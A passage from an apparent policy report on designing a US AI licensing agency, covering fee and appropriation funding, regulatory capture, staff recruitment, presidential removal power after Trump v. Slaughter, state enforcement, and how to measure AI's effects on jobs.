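The accounting board inspects audit firms, but its levy falls mainly on the companies those firms audit, in proportion to each company's market value. An audit firm that dislikes an inspection therefore can't respond by withholding the board's funding.

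### Dependence on Congress

An appropriation keeps company money out of the agency's accounts, but companies can still lobby the legislators who set the amount. Those legislators can weaken the agency by giving it a small budget, without having to vote openly against safety.

Fees offer less protection from this than they seem to. Congress still enacts the NRC's budget each year, and the FDA may collect drug fees only in amounts that an appropriation act specifies. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the FDA kept reviewing older drug applications with fees left over from earlier years, but it could not accept new ones that required a fee. At the end of fiscal 2025, it had enough in reserve for about 11.5 weeks. If a new AI agency had no reserve, Alder might have to wait for a shutdown to end before anyone could examine its finished model.

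To keep fees from replacing public money, Congress also lets the FDA spend drug fees only if it spends at least as much from appropriations on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. That minimum was $287.6 million in fiscal 2025, and the FDA spent $399.0 million from appropriations. The rule has kept some public money in the programme, but the minimum rises only with inflation, while the work has grown much faster. Fees covered 7% of the cost in fiscal 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), compared with 77% now. A law for an AI agency could instead require public money to cover a fixed share of the cost, such as half.

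Congress can also fund a regulator outside the yearly appropriations process. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in 2024. But the bureau's funding was still vulnerable. In 2025 its acting director told the Federal Reserve that he needed no money for the next quarter, and Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

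Fees also do not guarantee that a regulator keeps its staff. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that the government eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly 20% of the workforce, although fees paid for roughly 70% of drug review. The effect on reviewers is less clear. The FDA counted slightly more staff time on drug review in fiscal 2025 than the year before, but that count includes leave, so it may include people on leave who were about to depart.

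### Dependence on the companies that pay

Congress introduced drug fees in 1992, when the FDA was short of staff and reviews were slow. *PDUFA At-a-Glance* (2026), from the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, says the fees "do not influence or guarantee approval of any specific drug". That seems right as far as individual drugs are concerned. A company pays when it applies, whatever the FDA decides, and 80% of the planned revenue comes from annual charges on drugs already approved. The FDA pools the money, so no reviewer's salary depends on a particular application.

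The industry does influence the programme's terms, though. The law authorising the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the companies, such as how quickly it will finish reviews. Congress has generally accepted the result unchanged. Patients' groups and academics can comment, but they don't pay the fees. In February 2026, industry representatives asked the FDA why its fee-funded spending on staff had risen despite the layoffs, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. Anyone paying the fees might reasonably ask that, but these companies are regulated by the staff in question. The FDA published its proposed commitments for 2028 to 2032 in August (Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026)). Without new legislation, its authority to collect the fees ends on 30 September 2027.

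Hourly charges create a different pressure, because the company pays more for a longer review. The NRC's new rule, which follows an order from President Trump, caps what it can charge an applicant for many safety reviews. If an AI agency charged Alder $337 an hour with a cap of $500,000, the fees would cover about 1,480 hours. If the auditors then found something worrying that needed another 500 hours, the agency would have to find $168,500 elsewhere.

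### Deadlines and drug safety

Researchers have studied the review deadlines that came with the FDA's fees more closely than the fees themselves. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind.

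Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates were very uncertain. The true figure for withdrawals could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials also disputed the data, saying that some dates were wrong and that the agency's records did not support the finding.

Later studies mostly support the link. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. In 2017, a separate team led by Nicholas Downing found that, among 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, those approved close to the deadline had about 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems as other drugs. Reviewers may take longest over the most doubtful drugs, which would produce the same pattern without any rushing. Downing's team also found fewer problems after the fastest reviews, which fits that explanation.

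Faster reviews also help patients. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access under the fee law had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most 56,000. For an AI agency, the benefits of speed are harder to measure, and a released model may be impossible to recall. The agency could collect fees without copying the FDA's bargain if Congress set the review deadlines itself, after hearing from companies and the public, and let the agency extend them when the evidence was unclear.

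### Dependence on companies that can leave

Bank regulators face a problem that the FDA does not, because a bank can switch regulators by changing its charter. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw savings banks and was funded by their fees. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to it in 2007. Washington Mutual, which supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue, more than any other bank, collapsed in 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history. Senate investigators found that examiners had recorded hundreds of serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but the office had rarely forced the bank to fix them.

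The investigators couldn't show that fees caused the leniency. But Congress evidently saw a problem with the regulator, because its 2010 banking law abolished the office. An AI agency would have even fewer payers. If five developers paid equal shares, each would supply 20% of its fee income, a larger share than Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. Congress could remove the threat of developers leaving by requiring the licence for selling or using a model in the United States, wherever the company trained it, and by giving developers no alternative regulator.

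### What the AI bills would provide

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised three years of funding for CAISI at $100 million a year, ten times the centre's reported budget. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

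The draft gave CAISI a second source of funds. Its director could have charged independent verification organizations and large frontier developers enough to recover the centre's costs, but no more. The fees would have gone into a separate account that the director could spend from without further approval from Congress. In principle, this would have made CAISI less dependent on appropriations than the NRC or the FDA. But the section creating CAISI would have expired after three years, so the centre would soon have needed Congress to renew it, and recruits would have known that their jobs might end.

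The draft would have exempted scientists and engineers from the normal federal hiring and pay rules and allowed them salaries up to the Vice President's official rate, roughly $290,000. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, includes none of these measures. It creates an Under Secretary but provides no appropriation or special hiring authority. The Under Secretary could charge large developers only enough to cover the cost of registering them. If registration took two officials at $500,000 each, including overheads, the fee would raise $1 million a year, none of which could pay for writing the safety rules, licensing the private verifiers or reading their reports. The office would have to take staff and money for that work from the rest of the Commerce Department, whose Secretary could decide how much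 it got.

### Pay and the small pool of experts

Even the draft's higher pay ceiling would be far below what AI companies pay. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Few governments could match that, and an agency that tried would have trouble justifying it to taxpayers.

The UK AI Security Institute has recruited well on much less. Its budget was about £66 million (nearly $90 million) in 2025, and it advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 (about $190,000). It hired people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The work must have been part of the attraction, since it offers access to many companies' models and a chance to influence policy. But the institute has no power to license anyone, so its staff don't face the restrictions that a regulator's inspectors should face.

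Strict ethics rules and low pay make each other's effects worse. Suppose 300 people in the country could lead an audit of a frontier model, and 60% of them own company shares they can't sell. A ban on such shares leaves 120 candidates. If one in ten would accept the salary, the agency could hire from a pool of 12. Raising pay enough to persuade one in five would increase the pool to 24. Letting recruits sell their shares at an independent valuation would increase it to 30, even at the original salary. These figures are invented, but they suggest that giving recruits a fair way to sell their shares could help recruitment as much as a large pay rise, without weakening the ban.

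### Finding experts elsewhere

Term appointments of, say, four years would suit researchers who want to serve in government without making a career of it. But about a quarter of the staff would leave each year, and everyone would be thinking about their next job. Evidence from patent examiners suggests that favouritism is most likely when staff have their next job in mind. The agency would therefore need to bar term staff from working for more employers afterwards than it does permanent staff, and pay anyone the rules kept out of work.

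An academic on loan has a job to return to, and so has less reason to please Alder. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from universities, other governments and some nonprofits for two years, extendable by two more. It does not let companies lend staff. The June draft was less careful, because it asked CAISI to recommend rotations and fellowships to draw on expertise "from the private sector". AI companies fund some university research and supply computing power, so the disclosure rule for grants should cover borrowed academics too.

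The agency could borrow scientists from the Energy Department's national laboratories, who have security clearances and long experience testing dangerous technology. But some of the laboratories also work with AI companies. OpenAI announced an agreement in January 2025 to put its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A scientist with no shares in OpenAI might still hesitate to embarrass her laboratory's partner, and her recusal wouldn't help if all her colleagues were in the same position. The agency could instead borrow scientists from a laboratory that has no contract with the developer under review.

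Training its own inspectors would take the agency longest, but they would have no former colleagues at Alder. The NRC runs a training centre in Tennessee with simulated reactor control rooms. Bank examiners usually take about four years to qualify, and AI methods may change several times in that period. But much of an audit requires little knowledge of machine learning. A former bank examiner could have spotted Alder's late signatures, leaving the few specialists free to test the model.

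### A budget for five developers

The NRC's figures give a starting point for estimating the cost of a permanent audit team. Its hourly rate covers salaries, support staff and general overheads. At the 1,481 productive hours a year the NRC assumes, that comes to about $499,000 per technical employee, of which $228,000 is direct pay and benefits. If the AI agency paid the draft's maximum salary of about $290,000, plus 30% for benefits, each employee would cost about $150,000 more.

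An agency with 40 technical staff could assign four to each of five developers, have 15 specialists rotate among the companies, and use the other five to re-check their colleagues' work.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and overheads | 40 people at $499,000 | $20 million |
| Higher pay | $150,000 more for each person | $6 million |
| Computing for tests | $2 million per developer | $10 million |
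| Secure rooms, travel and outside specialists | A single allowance | $5 million |
| Pay during cooling-off periods | 10 people a year at $200,000 | $2 million |
| Total | | $43 million |

That comes to $8.6 million per developer, above the $3 million used earlier for a private high-assurance audit, because it pays for a standing office with its own computing. The staffing figure is a guess, and it affects the total most. With 80 people and twice as many in cooling-off periods, the total would be about $71 million. Computing is almost as uncertain, since the agency might need far more to test the largest models properly. The budget also leaves out rule-writing, licensing smaller companies, economic reports and lawsuits, which could easily cost as much again. Even so, the June draft's $100 million would probably have covered an office of this size.

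Developers could afford $8.6 million. A company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, so this would be roughly 0.26% of its annual AI spending.

Congress would pay half of the agency's budget, and a levy in proportion to AI spending seems the best basis for the companies' half. If the largest developer accounted for half of the industry's spending, it would pay about $10.8 million, a quarter of the agency's budget. If it refused to pay for a year, a reserve of 12 weeks of the agency's spending, about $9.9 million, would nearly cover the missing payment. The law could also fix the total levy and divide it among the companies covered, as the NRC does with its annual fees, so that if one developer left the market, the others would make up the difference the following year.

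A levy would also be steadier than charging for each application. In fiscal 2024, the FDA's application fees came in 25% below its estimate, while its annual fees came in 6% above. If the agency relied on application fees from only five companies, one postponed model could leave it well short of its budget, and officials might start hoping for more applications.

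## Can the agency be independent of the President?

Congress can still make the agency independent of AI companies, but it probably can't stop the President from dismissing the people who run it, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026) that the President can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for any reason. Congress can also make interference slower and more visible, and state officials could enforce rules that the President's appointees neglect.

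### Independent commissions since 1935

For about 90 years, an "independent agency" usually meant a commission of several members whom the President could dismiss only for cause, meaning reasons stated in the law. The FTC has the standard design. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", not for a disagreement over policy.

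President Franklin Roosevelt challenged this rule in 1933 by firing William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, because he wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal. After Humphrey died, his executor pursued the claim for his lost pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the estate. The justices reasoned that the FTC did not use the President's executive power but filled in the details of laws and judged disputes, which they called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work. Congress then created many other agencies, assuming they would have some independence from the White House, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

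Presidents still had influence because they nominated commissioners, usually chose the chair and could put pressure on an agency through its budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission had no written removal protection, though presidents treated its members as if they had it.

### Why the Court let the President fire commissioners

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's last two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued to get her job back. The Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

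Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President and makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. He can't do this alone, so other officials act for him. If he couldn't dismiss them, they could use his power against his wishes, and voters could not fairly hold him responsible for the result. Roberts also relied on history. In 1789 the first Congress set up the earliest departments on the understanding that the President could fire the officials who led them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the President could fire a postmaster. Lawyers call this view the unitary executive theory, and *A President Unbound* traces it to young lawyers in the Reagan administration, including Roberts.

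Roberts then identified three FTC powers as executive: writing binding rules, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court. An AI licensing agency would need much the same powers to write testing standards, audit Alder Labs (the fictional developer), decide whether to license its model, and ask a court to collect any fine. Judges would therefore almost certainly strike down a rule that the agency's leaders could be dismissed only for cause.

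If courts struck down the commissioners' protection from removal, they would probably leave the rest of the agency standing. The justices did not decide this question for the FTC, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, but in two earlier cases they removed the invalid protection and kept the agency. Congress could therefore give an AI commission strong powers, expecting it to be independent, and the President would end up controlling those powers. A clause cancelling the powers if the protection fell would prevent that, but a company that wanted no regulator could then abolish the agency by winning a lawsuit.

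Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution doesn't mention removal. She read the debate of 1789 as being about whether the President could dismiss officials at all, which left open whether Congress could limit the reasons. Presidents of both parties had since signed laws creating dozens of protected commissions, and she thought elected politicians should decide which work to insulate from party politics. The agencies she listed as affected include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the closest existing models for licensing AI. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of cherry-picking his historical evidence. Whichever side is right about the history, Congress has to design an agency under the ruling as it stands.

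The ruling may also affect the agency's staff. According to Lawfare, principal officers are those whom no other officer supervises, while inferior officers have significant authority but work under a principal officer. Older cases let Congress protect some inferior officers from dismissal, and the justices did not say whether those cases still hold. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. An auditor who reported a flaw in Alder's model might then have less protection than people in similar jobs at other agencies had in the past.

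### The Federal Reserve's exception

On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By 5 votes to 4, the justices let her keep her post while she fought the removal, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains. They held that the President must give a governor notice and a chance to answer the charges, and that the law protecting governors is constitutional.

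Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, justified the difference by history. The first Congress created the Bank of the United States to help keep the currency sound, and private shareholders, not the President, controlled its directors. He saw the Federal Reserve as its successor. NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) quotes him on the "ruinous financial panics" that followed when the country gave up an independent bank. The government had not asked the Court to strike down the governors' protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in the Federal Reserve case but joined the majority in the FTC case, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

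Supporters of an independent AI agency could argue that it needs the same protection for the same reason. A President facing an election might want lower interest rates now and leave the inflation to his successor. He might also want a popular AI model released before the vote, though its dangers could take years to appear. Test results, like interest-rate decisions, are less useful if people suspect that politicians influenced them. Roberts accepted that the Bank's tradition could adapt to modern circumstances, and Sotomayor asked why it should apply only to money.

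The arguments against an exception are stronger. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the justices may look for an example from the founding era before they accept another protected office. The nearest example for AI is the Patent Act of 1790, under which the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General decided which inventions deserved a patent, and the President could dismiss all three. The Bank is also an awkward model because private shareholders chose most of its directors. An AI regulator run that way could give the industry the influence that the 2023 framework was meant to prevent. Most importantly, the agency would spend its time making rules for private companies and enforcing them, as the FTC does.

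Congress could try to make AI regulation independent by having the Federal Reserve charter AI companies, since the President cannot freely dismiss its governors. But Jones Day (2026) notes that nobody knows how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while keeping that protection. Adding AI licences could put its independence in setting interest rates at risk.

A narrower option would be a separate tribunal to hear appeals from companies like Alder. The justices left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. A protected tribunal could overturn a licence refusal that the White House ordered to punish a company. It would be less useful against an approval that the White House ordered as a favour, unless the law let someone other than the applicant appeal.

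### White House review of rules

A President can influence an agency without firing anyone. Since 1981, presidents have required departments to send proposed rules with large economic effects for review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. Independent commissions were largely exempt until 2025, when Executive Order 14215 extended the review to many of them, as Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion in the FTC case.

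If the AI agency proposed a rule on testing for hacking ability, White House staff could therefore ask for changes before the public saw it. A decision on Alder's own licence is not a rule, so this review probably wouldn't cover it, but an adviser could still call the agency's head. A later President could revoke the order. Congress could try to exempt the agency, but the exemption would offer little protection if the President could dismiss a head who refused to make the changes he wanted.

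Gorsuch also described how presidents can extend their control to lower-ranking staff. Civil service law protects most staff from arbitrary dismissal but not those in policy-making posts, and a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more positions into that category. Congress could state in the agency's law that auditors and model testers do not make policy. That would protect them from reclassification, though perhaps not from a court that extended Roberts's reasoning.

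### The case for presidential control

An agency that could stop a company from releasing its main product would be one of the most powerful regulators in the country. Its decisions could affect jobs, military strength and relations with China, so it is reasonable to want an elected official to be responsible for them. If five commissioners with seven-year terms blocked a useful medical model, or approved one that helped criminals shut down a power grid, the public could not vote them out. Caruso (2026) argues in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* that the old protections against removal left such officials with "no meaningful check on their power". Caruso was writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes many government regulations.

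Roberts added that agencies independent of the President are still subject to politics. They become more dependent on Congress, which writes their budgets and whose members companies can lobby. Protection from dismissal can also protect a regulator whom industry has captured. Humphrey had close connections with lumber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation. If a new President found that an AI commissioner was quietly helping Alder, he would need strong evidence to remove her under for-cause protection, but he could now replace her the same day.

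This argument depends on the President being harder to influence than the commissioner, and he may not be. A large developer can offer a President campaign money and public praise, and his advisers may own shares in its suppliers. He could also use the agency against a company he disliked. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that a President who controls every regulator could use one after another against a business that was out of favour. When the government blocked Anthropic's best models in June 2026, citing security, outsiders could not easily tell whether the government's dispute with the company had played a part.

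Elections are also a crude check. Voters choose a President every four years on dozens of issues, and a second-term President can't run again. Presidential control therefore works best when the public can see what the President told the agency to do.

### What Congress can still require

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options that remain open, though they differ greatly in strength.

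**Senate confirmation** gives senators a say in who runs the agency and a chance to get public promises from a nominee, but it can't keep a good official in office. The President may fill a single head's post with an acting official for months. The general law on vacancies does not allow this for members of most independent commissions, which is one advantage a commission still has over a single head.

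Fixed terms and party balance now give an agency little independence on their own. A President can fire a commissioner in the first week of a seven-year term, and can fire every member from the other party. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled. Fixed terms still mean that a new President inherits his predecessor's commissioners unless he publicly dismisses them.

Voting rules can make party balance matter again. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to license a model, and three members belong to the President's party. At least one of the other two must agree. If the President fires both, the commission can't license any model until the Senate confirms a replacement. The rule must require four votes regardless of vacancies, because a rule requiring four-fifths of the members present would let the remaining three decide alone.

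The same rule would backfire under a system of emergency orders like the FRONTIER Act's. A developer could keep selling its model unless officials acted, so a President who wanted to leave Alder alone would only have to keep the seats empty. Congress should therefore require broad agreement to approve a model or weaken a safeguard, but only a simple majority to suspend a model. An empty seat could then delay the approval of a safe model too.

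**Expert qualifications** still apply after the President dismisses an official, because the replacement must meet them too. The law could require experience in computer security or accident investigation and exclude anyone who had recently worked for an AI developer. The requirements can't be so narrow that Congress in effect picks the person.

Courts can enforce **duties and deadlines** set by law. If the law says the agency must publish testing rules within 180 days, a judge can order it to act, whoever is President. Judges are far less willing to tell officials whom to prosecute, and they rarely second-guess technical judgement. Alder could easily sue over a refused licence, but a citizen who feared a careless approval would struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require.

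**Published findings** are probably the best protection against quiet pressure. The law could require the agency to publish, within 30 days of each audit, a summary without trade secrets, the auditors' recommendation and the head's reasons for any departure from it. If the President told her to approve Alder-4 against that advice, she would have to justify the decision in public. Without such a duty, a government can stop publishing, as the Commerce Department's AI testing centre reportedly did in 2026.

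An inspector general could investigate interference from inside the agency and report to Congress. However, the President can dismiss inspectors general too. The law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but in January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. An inspector general is therefore more useful for uncovering a subordinate's misconduct than for resisting a President.

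**A body in the legislative branch** would be the most independent of the President. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work. The obvious model is the Government Accountability Office, whose head the President cannot fire. A similar AI office could review the agency's decisions, rerun model tests and publish the results.

An office inside Congress could not refuse a licence, write binding rules or sue a developer, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The office would also depend on Congress instead of the President. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by cutting off its funding.

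### State attorneys general

Unlike a congressional office, state attorneys general can take a company to court. Voters elect most of them, and the President can't dismiss any. If Alder hid a serious escape and the Commerce Department did nothing, a state that had opted in to enforcing the FRONTIER Act could still sue for penalties.

But the bill would also let the Justice Department take over such a case. This could keep two states from demanding contradictory remedies, or a lawsuit from exposing a secret security investigation. It may also help the bill survive a constitutional challenge, because some judges object to anyone outside the President's control enforcing federal law. But Justice Department lawyers answer to the President. He could have them take over the case against Alder and settle it on lenient terms, so the state's independence would be weakest when the President wanted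 to protect a company. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state remain a party to the case and requiring a judge to hear the state's objections before approving any settlement.

States have a firmer position when they enforce their own laws, since the Justice Department can't take over those cases. But it can ask a court to strike down a state law, and it already has a task force that challenges state AI laws. Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, would be more damaging. If the FRONTIER Act as introduced displaced Illinois's audit law, and the federal office were then captured or left without staff, Illinois could not order the audits itself. Under Representative Trahan's revision, a state with a stricter law could keep enforcing it.

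Developers reasonably object to following many different sets of rules, and a large state can in effect set policy for people who can't vote there. State attorneys general are politicians too, and some may care more about publicity than about building a careful case. Few of them have staff who could test a frontier model.

Congress could meet part of this objection by preempting state laws only after the federal office has issued its rules and completed its first audits, and by letting those laws apply again if the office misses a year's audits or stops publishing its findings. A court would have to decide whether these conditions had been met, so they should be simple facts, such as a date or a number of reports. Developers that want one national standard would then have a reason to lobby for an effective federal office.

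## How would the agency track effects on jobs and the economy?

The 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office gives no detail on the agency's duty to report on economic impacts. A bill would therefore have to specify which effects to count, what data to use, how often to report and whether the findings would affect anyone's licence.

A company that adopts AI can lay people off, leave jobs unfilled when people quit, cancel planned hiring, cut hours, hold down pay or hire people to run the new systems. Layoffs are the easiest of these to count but may not be the most important.

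The agency would find it hard to base licensing decisions on these findings. If call-centre employment fell by 10% in a year, several developers' models and a lot of older software would have contributed, and the agency could not fairly blame Alder Labs, the fictional developer. Refusing to license a safe model to protect jobs would also be a political choice that Congress should make openly. The findings could instead trigger help for workers, just as extended unemployment benefits start automatically when a state's unemployment passes a set level.

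### What the available data miss

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses, which take turns answering through the year. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, so an accountancy firm that only drafted emails with a chatbot could reasonably have answered no. The bureau then broadened the question to any business function, and the reported share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to about 17%. Most of that increase must have come from the new wording, so the old and new figures don't form a single trend. The headline figure also counts firms rather than workers, so a bakery that writes its menu with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that automates a department.

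Payroll records show who is employed, by age and occupation, and cover far more people than household surveys do. If a survey finds 600 young people in AI-exposed jobs, chance alone can move that number by 8% either way, enough to hide a real fall of 5%. But each payroll company has data only on its own clients. A payroll chart published by SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute, covers only firms that used the same payroll service for five years, so it leaves out start-ups founded during that time, including new AI companies. A payroll company can also stop sharing its data, as ADP, the largest American payroll processor, reportedly did with the Federal Reserve in 2025.

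Job advertisements can show a change in hiring before payrolls do. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026), the recruitment site ZipRecruiter found that entry-level jobs fell from 43.4% of postings in March 2023 to 38.6% in March 2026. That share would also fall if employers advertised the same number of entry-level jobs and a larger number of senior ones. One advertisement may cover ten vacancies or none, and small employers often hire without advertising.

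AI companies have the most direct evidence of what people use their models for. Anthropic, for example, sorts conversations with its Claude models by the occupational task they resemble, and separates those where the user hands over the whole task from those where the user works alongside the model. These data cover only one company's customers, and Anthropic chose the sorting method itself. They also don't show what happened after the conversation, and a student asking for help with code may look much like a professional programmer.

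### New York's tick-box

In March 2025 New York's labour department added a question to the notice that employers must file before a mass layoff or plant closure. Employers tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses and then name the technology, according to National Law Review. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, filed notices in the following year and none ticked the box.

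Some of those companies probably should have ticked the box. Even if AI had contributed to only one layoff in 50, the chance that none of 160 honestly completed notices would report it is about 4%.

Employers have been more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for 142,393 U.S. cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Another tracker, SkillSyncer, reported that AI or automation was cited in 56% of the layoff events it had recorded by July. The two percentages don't necessarily conflict, because SkillSyncer counted events and Challenger counted jobs.

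Incentives may explain much of the difference between the notices and the announcements. Investors may like to hear that AI lets a company manage with fewer people, so executives have some reason to exaggerate its role in public. On a government form, the same admission brings bad publicity and no benefit. The rules are also unclear. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, call the box mandatory, but Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that employers still need guidance on what counts and whether they must answer. He suggested that the checkbox would mean little until they get it.

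Even with better answers, the form would still have a narrow reach. A layoff of at least 250 full-time employees within 30 days is one of the events that require a notice, but a company that stops hiring 300 graduates a year does not have to file one.

California will ask for more detail under a law Governor Newsom signed in September. Employers will have to state how many layoffs AI or other automation substantially caused, which job functions they will automate and what type of technology they are using. The state will publish a summary every quarter. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027, though Giella gives July. Employers will still judge the cause themselves, and the extra questions give them another reason to decide that AI wasn't responsible.

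California has also announced a tracker that uses unemployment insurance claims, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026). The tracker doesn't depend on employers' explanations, but it will miss most graduates who never found a first job, because they generally can't claim benefits.

### The gap among young workers

Researchers have found the clearest change in first jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford used ADP's records of millions of workers up to June 2026. Each occupation had a score for its exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of its work AI could do or help with. They compared employment among workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

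They found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. It had fallen by about 11%, while their peers' employment had risen by about 10% (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group, so the 19% figure doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

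The gap has widened steadily since August 2025, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Earlier versions of the study reported 13% and 16%, but they used a different measure, so the three figures can't show how fast the gap grew.

Critics have proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply from March 2022 and made expansion more expensive. The original study partly accounts for this by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time, since a company-wide hiring cut would have affected both groups. This method can't rule out a cause that affects only junior office jobs. Remote work may be such a cause, because beginners are harder to train from a distance.

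### How a third cause misleads the comparison

The usual method is a difference-in-differences comparison:

estimated effect = change in exposed jobs − change in unexposed jobs

Suppose AI has had no effect, but remote work has cut the number of young people in jobs that can be done from home by a hypothetical 20%. Most AI-exposed jobs are desk jobs, so the number of young people in them would fall more than in other jobs.

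| Young workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI, can work from home | 800 | 640 | −20% |
| Exposed to AI, on site | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| **All exposed jobs** | **1,000** | **840** | **−16%** |
| Not exposed, can work from home | 200 | 160 | −20% |
| Not exposed, on site | 800 | 800 | 0% |
| **All unexposed jobs** | **1,000** | **960** | **−4%** |

The estimated effect of AI is −16% − (−4%), or a fall of 12 percentage points, even though AI had no effect. The researcher can avoid this mistake by comparing remote jobs only with other remote jobs, and on-site jobs only with on-site jobs, because the change is then the same in both groups. Conversely, if AI had caused the whole decline, a researcher who compared only remote and on-site jobs would wrongly attribute a 12-point fall to remote work.

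To separate the causes, the agency needs enough jobs that are exposed to one but not the other. If only ten of the 1,000 exposed workers were on site, one resignation would change the on-site group's result by 10 percentage points.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) analyzes 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When it estimates the effects of AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either (two standard deviations) predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When it estimates both effects together, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

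The timing also suggests that AI isn't the only cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. That timing doesn't fit remote work perfectly either, because offices had emptied two years earlier. It fits the rise in interest rates at least as well.

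Other research is mixed. Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than those in other occupations, and found no consistent harm in AI-exposed occupations. The first version of the Stanford study, however, reported that its result did not come only from jobs that people can do remotely. Of the two main studies, one measures the number of young people in work and the other measures the junior share of hiring. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they could have missed an AI effect that grew in 2026.

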